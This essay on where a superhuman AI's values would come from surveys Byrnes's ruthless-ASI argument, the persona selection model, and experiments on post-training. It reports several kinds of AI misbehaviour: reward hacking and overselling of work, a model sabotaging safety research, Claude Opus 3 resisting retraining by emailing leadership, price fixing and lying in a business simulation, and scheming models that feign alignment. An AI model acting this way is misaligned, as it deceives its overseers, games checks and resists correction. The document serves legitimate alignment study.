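AlphaZero shows that a system can surpass people without learning from human examples, so machine learning in general is not limited to human ability. It provides no evidence about the limits of predicting human text, because it was never trained to predict it. It also had no human characters to draw on, so any aims it has when it plays come from the reward for winning.

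## Where a superhuman system's values would come from

AlphaZero aims only to win its games, which is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board. A system that ran a company or a laboratory at a superhuman level would have to make choices such as whether to lie to investors or hide a failed experiment. Its choices would depend on its values, meaning its preferences among outcomes and ways of reaching them. Most writers on the subject assume that a system's values come from the same part of its training as its abilities, so their views on where a superhuman system's values would come from depend on whether they think prediction can produce superhuman ability.

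### Rewards for results

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the bleakest answer in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he accepts that imitation stops near human ability. ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Unless someone first invents a way to prevent it, Byrnes expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, without caring whether anyone lives or dies.

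An AI that could build innovative companies for years without help, or invent new branches of science, could not be choosing its actions at random, because random actions would practically never have those results. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, only two things could explain how it finds the right actions.

One is consequentialism, which here means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do this by looking for whatever maximises an objective, and they avoid harmful methods only if the objective penalises the harm. Byrnes says that such algorithms turn "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which might mean drugging the human. They also turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". People evolved social instincts that make most of them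 less ruthless than this, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent.

The other explanation is imitation, in which an AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does the same. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their ability this way. He cites Yue and colleagues, who found that base models catch up with reinforced ones given many attempts. Models that imitate people are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not ruthless.

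This leaves two possibilities. If language models continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on consequentialism. Otherwise, someone will get language models far beyond human text by adding consequentialism to them. Byrnes expects a new method to come first, but predicts that the superintelligence would be ruthless in either case. On this view, today's assistants are fairly safe because imitation limits them to roughly human ability, and superintelligence would not resemble them because it could not be built under that limit.

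Byrnes wrote this in February 2026, nine months before Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped find the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. It goes well beyond anything in Claude's training text, which counts against the prediction that language models will stay close to what people have written. But reinforcement learning may have supplied much of the ability, so the proof isn't evidence against the prediction of ruthlessness.

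In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes also proposes a harder test than a single theorem, which is to seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans were once in a similar position and invented writing, science and industry without outside training data. Byrnes thinks today's language models could not do this because they handle large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material badly when it is only in their context window, so they would have to keep training on their own discoveries.

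The models would then need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate if they keep whatever seems right. Checking ideas against results would prevent this, but Byrnes argues that such a check amounts to an objective that the models learn to maximise. Over time, training on this objective would also dilute what they had learned from people. If each century added as much training as the original pretraining, human text would make up half of all training after one century and 1% after 99.

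One commenter replied that developers could continue to train the models' character throughout this process. If 5% of each century's training reinforced good character, that share would not shrink as the centuries passed. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that such measures would keep roughly human-level AIs nice, but was less sure about superintelligence. People also interpret new experiences through values they already hold, and an AI with a decent character might do the same. Still, 5% might be too little if the other 95% of the training pushed in the opposite direction.

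Another commenter objected that a perfect imitation of people would invent writing and science too, since people did. A failure in the box would then show that the models imitate people badly, not that imitation itself is limited. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate how he learns it, at least not in a way that would also work for a field nobody has invented yet.

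The same commenter wondered whether good enough written notes could make up for this, so that clever people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things. Byrnes thinks they obviously could not. If they had never seen linear algebra, each of them would need far more than an hour to absorb its concepts, so none could add to it before forgetting. This is a strong reason to think a model must change as it learns, but it doesn't show that the change has to make the model ruthless.

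Commenters also questioned the choice between ruthless consequentialism and harmless imitation. One said that people learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Another pointed out that even people who are not sociopaths are often ruthless when they hold a lot of power, which a superhuman system might also have.

How much rewards for results change an assistant's conduct also depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. Suppose an assistant makes an honest attempt 99 times in 100 and cheats once, and the automatic check always accepts the cheat. Training strengthens the attempts that pass, and some of those are cheats:

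| Honest attempts that pass | Share of passing attempts that are cheats |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If a better check catches nine cheats in ten, the last figure falls to 50%. The remaining cheats are all ones the check missed, so "it's bad to lie" could turn into "it's bad to get caught". An assistant that behaves well in ordinary work may therefore change most when it trains on tasks near the limit of its ability.

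Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current assistants that oversell their work. The author mainly discusses Anthropic's models, and often gives them tasks that are very difficult or whose results are hard to check. The author thinks this use probably makes the problems more common or easier to see, as one would expect from the table. This doesn't show that training on results caused the overselling, since people also oversell their work.

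### Whether a simulated villain could be dangerous

If characters can be no more capable than the people who wrote the training text, that also limits how dangerous a malicious character can be. The LessWrong user habryka made this argument in early 2026, in a discussion on *1a3orn's Shortform*. 1a3orn had started the discussion by posting a letter that Claude Opus 3 wrote during a retraining experiment. The model had tried several times to email Anthropic's leadership to object to losing its concern for animals. The discussion later turned to assistants that take on a malicious role because of a flaw in their training.

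Habryka argued that a model playing a villain still mostly follows the patterns of its training text, so its abilities are "probably roughly capped at a human level". Nothing has optimised its thinking for gaining power. A system that was really good at pursuing a bad goal would pretend to be perfectly aligned, since that would serve the goal best, so open villainy is a sign of weak optimisation. Habryka expects predictors to develop many vastly superhuman abilities, so this cap applies to the characters, not the network that plays them.

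The person on the other side was apparently Sam Marks, because the comments describe a forthcoming piece on AIs as personas and preview two arguments that later appeared in *The Persona Selection Model*. Marks pointed to a model that learned to cheat during training, took on a malicious character and then sabotaged safety research. A character could also seek power to reach some other goal, without behaving like a cartoon villain. If so, developers would have extra ways to prevent it, such as training the model to act like a nice person or changing which characters appear in its training text.

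Marks took the argument for a cap seriously but considered it uncertain. Assistants already know things that no person in the training text knew, such as the exact format for sending commands to their software tools. The network seems to model the assistant as a character with this knowledge, and the assistant otherwise behaves like a recognisable character. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a much larger step beyond human knowledge. Researchers could now test habryka's view by checking whether models with that level of ability behave less like characters than weaker models do.

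Both sides also cited how assistants respond to prompts. The exact wording of a question used to strongly affect the quality of the answer, but now it matters much less. Habryka saw this as a sign that reinforcement learning is moving models away from the characters in their training text. A third commenter thought the change made models more like people, who can also understand a badly worded question.

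This third commenter was probably Adele Lopez, who elsewhere describes personas in nearly the same words, as human-predictors turned around to generate text. The commenter mainly argued that predicting people requires predicting how they pursue goals, so most of a model's own ability to pursue goals should come from its characters. Reinforcement learning should then build on this ability instead of creating a new one. A system that became dangerously capable this way might still have recognisably human motives.

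### What might be behind the character

An actress can be cleverer than the person she plays and can have different aims. If a predictor's superhuman ability never shows in its characters, it matters whether the predictor has aims of its own.

Marks and colleagues find that the assistant's character explains many otherwise puzzling results. Their persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about the assistant, so training it to give an answer makes it more like a character who would give that answer. For example, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, and it began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because following such a request is no sign of malice. Another model learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and then stated that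 the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

Studies of the networks' internal activity support this account. In GPT-4o, the pattern that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Another study found that, in several models, a direction in this activity separates the assistant from other characters. That direction already existed in their base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

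A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that some of this evidence would have fitted the theory whichever way it came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had stayed harmless, supporters of the theory could have said that it had correctly inferred a careless programmer. A co-author replied that the training examples added flaws for no apparent reason, which careless people rarely do. The commenter disagreed about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to dismiss. The commenter also pointed out that predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence than explanations made afterwards.

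Even if the character explains a lot, it may not explain everything. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what else there might be.

On the operating-system view, the network runs the assistant character as a computer runs a program. The network has no goals of its own, so all the system's goals belong to the character. Any superhuman ability in the network could then serve only the character's goals, and making the character safe would be enough to make the system safe.

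On the shoggoth view, named after an H. P. Lovecraft monster, the network has its own goals, possibly quite unlike human ones, and plays the assistant only because this serves them. In an unfamiliar situation it might stop playing the assistant, and we couldn't predict what it would do next from the assistant's personality.

On the router view, the network has a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. If developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation, the mechanism might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. The system would then pursue a goal that none of the characters has, but that goal would be easy to predict from the training.

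A router can make a system deceptive even if none of its characters is deceptive. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob really doesn't know the answer, so checking each character's honesty wouldn't reveal the deception.

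A coin-flip experiment shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks. Heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, a kind of task the model prefers. Tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, which it strongly prefers to avoid. The message broke off just before giving the result, and the model had to continue it.

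The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and swapped the sides of the coin, which gave 50 versions. The finished model again strongly favoured the result that led to the preferred task. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The finished model favored one side of the coin even though it was writing the user's words here, not the assistant's. This preference makes it a much worse predictor of a fair coin. If we count only the two possible results, its average loss is about 3.2 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives each side 50%. After post-training, the network was therefore no longer a pure predictor.

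Marks and colleagues say that their observations provide little evidence for choosing among three views of what the network had become. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on preferences like the assistant's. On the operating-system view, the assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, including what it writes as other people. A third possibility is that the network has learned to tell stories in which events go the way the assistant would like.

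Other tests outside the usual conversation format gave equally mixed results. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without marking it as a user's message, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, since a network with firm goals of its own would probably show them more often outside conversations. But when they gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of instructions for making a biological weapon, it always changed the subject, even though no assistant was supposed to be speaking.

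Marks and colleagues think a system's goals may come mostly from the character it simulates, because post-training may add little that is fundamentally new and reusing an existing character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who studies how such training generalises, Evans similarly guesses that when models pursue goals in sophisticated ways, they mostly do so through personas. But AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can also produce goals that belong to no character, and Marks and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for this.

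The comparison with forelimbs also shows how a character might survive while its values change. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of superintelligence. In it, developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and then train it heavily to complete long tasks. The model gradually stops counting convenient statements as lies. It also learns to help its users by gathering information and resources, which it wants for their own sake after enough training.

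One of the authors asked whether these goals would belong to the assistant or the network. The commenter answered that they would belong to the assistant, but that the distinction would be breaking down by then. A system might still be the assistant its developers trained but no longer be honest in any sense they would recognise, just as a flipper is still a forelimb but is useless for climbing.

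### Beyond any human example

If developers could extend a good human character to superhuman ability, the character might keep its values. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* and *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, both from 2026, argue that this is unlikely to work because no training text shows how a superhuman character really behaves.

*Taking the Training Wheels Off* uses the example of Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asking what Finch would do is a good guide to everyday decisions, but he never had superhuman abilities, so any answer about what he would do with them is a guess. Even a correct guess might not help, since a good lawyer could still use godlike powers badly. The paper compares the method to having a class of 30 preschoolers choose the kindest child among them, then working out from that child how an adult should live.

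*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument and explains why it might stop working. The paper compares the network to a market in which rival rules bet on the next token. During pretraining, the rules that predict human text well gain influence. A little post-training then shifts influence among these rules, which is why a few examples are enough to produce a helpful assistant. No rule has gained influence by predicting a real superintelligence, because the training text contains none.

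A character can guide a model's reasoning when the choice is familiar. If a robot is making coffee and a baby is in its way, a friendly character would not think of kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea if it came up. But a superintelligence would also have to make choices involving concepts that no human has. The author illustrates this with made-up words, asking what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge".

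As people grow up, they also meet new concepts and revise their values. The author argues that a network can learn how good people behave without learning how good people change. Reinforcement learning would then develop the character by a different process from the one that develops people. The author writes that we would not choose to become superintelligent by doing endless programming and maths problems while someone gave us heroin and electric shocks. In a reply, the author compares the two processes to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and then having a friend shoot an arrow at the same wall, where it will most likely miss the paint.

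Developers can test a model at each stage and correct it, but this helps only as long as they can tell good conduct from bad. They may not be able to when the model makes choices that nobody else understands.

The essay's comparison with people also favours people less than it seems to. As one commenter pointed out, people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no examples of kind superhuman people to follow. Choosing among embryos might be safe but would reach a limit, and directly enhancing the brain might have some of the same problems as reinforcement learning. The difficulty may therefore apply to any mind that becomes much more capable, not only to language models.

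Another commenter doubted that a model would ever notice that it was superintelligent and have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. The motives that developers had strengthened all along would probably persist. The danger would be a character that had been misaligned from the beginning without anyone having a chance to see it, because it had only pretended to be virtuous. It might behave differently once it had enough power to stop pretending.

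A further reply compares the reinforced model to the original model with lucky sampling. If training only selects answers that the ordinary character could have given, there is a limit to how much more common it can make a dangerous answer. Suppose the character would choose a disastrous plan once in a billion attempts, and training keeps the best of every thousand attempts. Even if the disastrous plan always ranks best, it makes up at most one in a million of the attempts kept. After three rounds of such selection, however, the limit rises to 10⁻⁹ × 1,000³ = 1, so the plan could make up all of them. The argument is therefore reassuring only about small amounts of reinforcement learning.

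Some commenters hope to avoid the problem by stopping at human level. Developers could build AI safety researchers with good characters and roughly human abilities, since the training text contains people like that, and leave the work on superintelligence to them. This would work best if abilities rose evenly, but assistants already surpass people in parts of mathematics, so these researchers would probably be superhuman in some ways from the start.

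Whether human examples are enough may depend on what goodness is. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds tend to form the same basic concepts because those concepts fit the world. If goodness is one of these concepts, the good characters in human text would cluster around it, and a more capable model could use them to get closer to it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* doubts this, because people who claim to have a simple account of the good usually leave out much of what its author values.

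*Taking the Training Wheels Off* suggests a test that doesn't need a superintelligence. One could train a model on the values of the Old English poem *Beowulf*, make the model more capable, and see whether it concludes that animal welfare matters. If it did so without anyone teaching it modern values, this would be evidence that a model can improve on its moral examples. It would be difficult to build a capable model from text that doesn't already contain that conclusion.

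A commenter tried something similar with Talkie, a small language model that has no information about moral changes since 1930. Its answers about homosexuality were more accepting when the question presented homosexuality positively, and much harsher when the question was neutral. This looks more like agreement with the user than moral progress, but Talkie's small size makes it a poor test of what a stronger model would do.

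The author would like researchers to practise aligning capable models that have no good characters to copy. Removing moral writing from the training text would not be enough, because textbooks and well-made code also show people being helpful. An alternative is to pretrain a model on as much bad behaviour as possible and see how far post-training can correct it. If post-training made even this model behave well, good conduct would depend less on human role models than the developers of current methods seem to assume. One commenter thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone could develop such methods. The author agreed that time was short but still thought the work was necessary.

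Another way to address the lack of examples is to write some. Marks and colleagues want developers to generate stories about AIs that behave admirably and add them to the training text. They think this is especially useful for traits that human characters seldom need, such as being comfortable with being switched off or cooperating with many copies of oneself. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which found that finished assistants behaved better when the pretraining text contained more descriptions of good AI behaviour and worse when it contained more descriptions of bad behaviour.

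Lopez looks to pretraining for a different reason. Lopez thinks no later Anthropic model has had ethics as coherent and principled as Claude Opus 3's, and also reports seeing private evidence that base models already have many of the finished assistants' traits. If so, a model's character may depend largely on accidents of pretraining, and it might be cheaper to train many small models and scale up the one with the best character. Others can't check the private evidence, but Lopez's account suggests that adding good examples may not produce the same character every time.

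Like a novelist writing a fictional genius, writers of such stories can't show a superintelligence solving a problem they can't solve themselves. But they can show an AI admitting a mistake or refusing to deceive its users, because this takes no special ability. So values that apply the same way at every level of ability, such as not lying, are easier to put into a story than judgements about situations nobody yet understands.

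### Testing whether values follow ability

All three lines of argument link a system's values to the source of its ability, but several experiments have changed a model's values without making it more capable. Training a model to write insecure code doesn't make it more intelligent, but it may lead the model to express a wish to harm people. In the coin-flip experiment, a preference appeared during post-training, although the model had learned most of what it knew in pretraining. Tice and colleagues changed how assistants behaved by changing how the pretraining text described AI.

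A commenter on *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* expects this separation to last. Current models don't seem to develop strong views about the long-term future from rewards for short tasks. The commenter suspects one could train an extremely capable programming model to pursue any of several visions of the future without making it worse at programming. Nobody has tried this at a superhuman level, where the training for ability would be much longer.

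Training a model for longer to improve its abilities could still change its values indirectly. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profits. It fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. Reinforcement learning may have trained it to put results first, or it may have been playing a ruthless businessperson like those in its training text. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't use it to determine where the values came from.

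A better test would use four copies of one base model. Developers would further pretrain two copies on stories about admirable AIs and the other two on the same amount of unrelated text. They would then train one copy from each pair briefly with reinforcement learning that rewards results, and the other copy for much longer. If the stories improved behaviour after the short training but made no difference after the long training, the rewards would have overridden the character. If the stories made as much difference after the long training as after the short, values would depend less on the source of ability than Byrnes expects. The behaviour tests would need to include tasks that are hard to do honestly, because rewards favour cheating most on those tasks.

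The table gives the most likely source of values for each way a system might become superhuman, with observations that would support it.

| Source of superhuman ability | Likely source of values | Observations that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for results | The rewards, unless other training counteracts them | Cheating increases with the amount of training on results, even when developers continue to train good character |
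| The predictor, with all goals belonging to the character | The character that post-training selects | Tests of the character predict what the system does in unfamiliar situations |
| The predictor, with a mechanism that switches characters | Whatever post-training rewarded the mechanism for | The system pursues a goal that none of its characters has, and does so by changing character |
| The predictor, with goals of its own | Unknown, and possibly unlike human values | The same unexplained preference appears whichever character is speaking |
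| A human character extended beyond human examples | The people in the training text, if their values carry over | A capable model trained on the values of *Beowulf* arrives at later moral views that nobody taught it |
| An AI character extended from examples written for the purpose | The writers of those examples | Models that read different examples still behave differently after the same long training on results |
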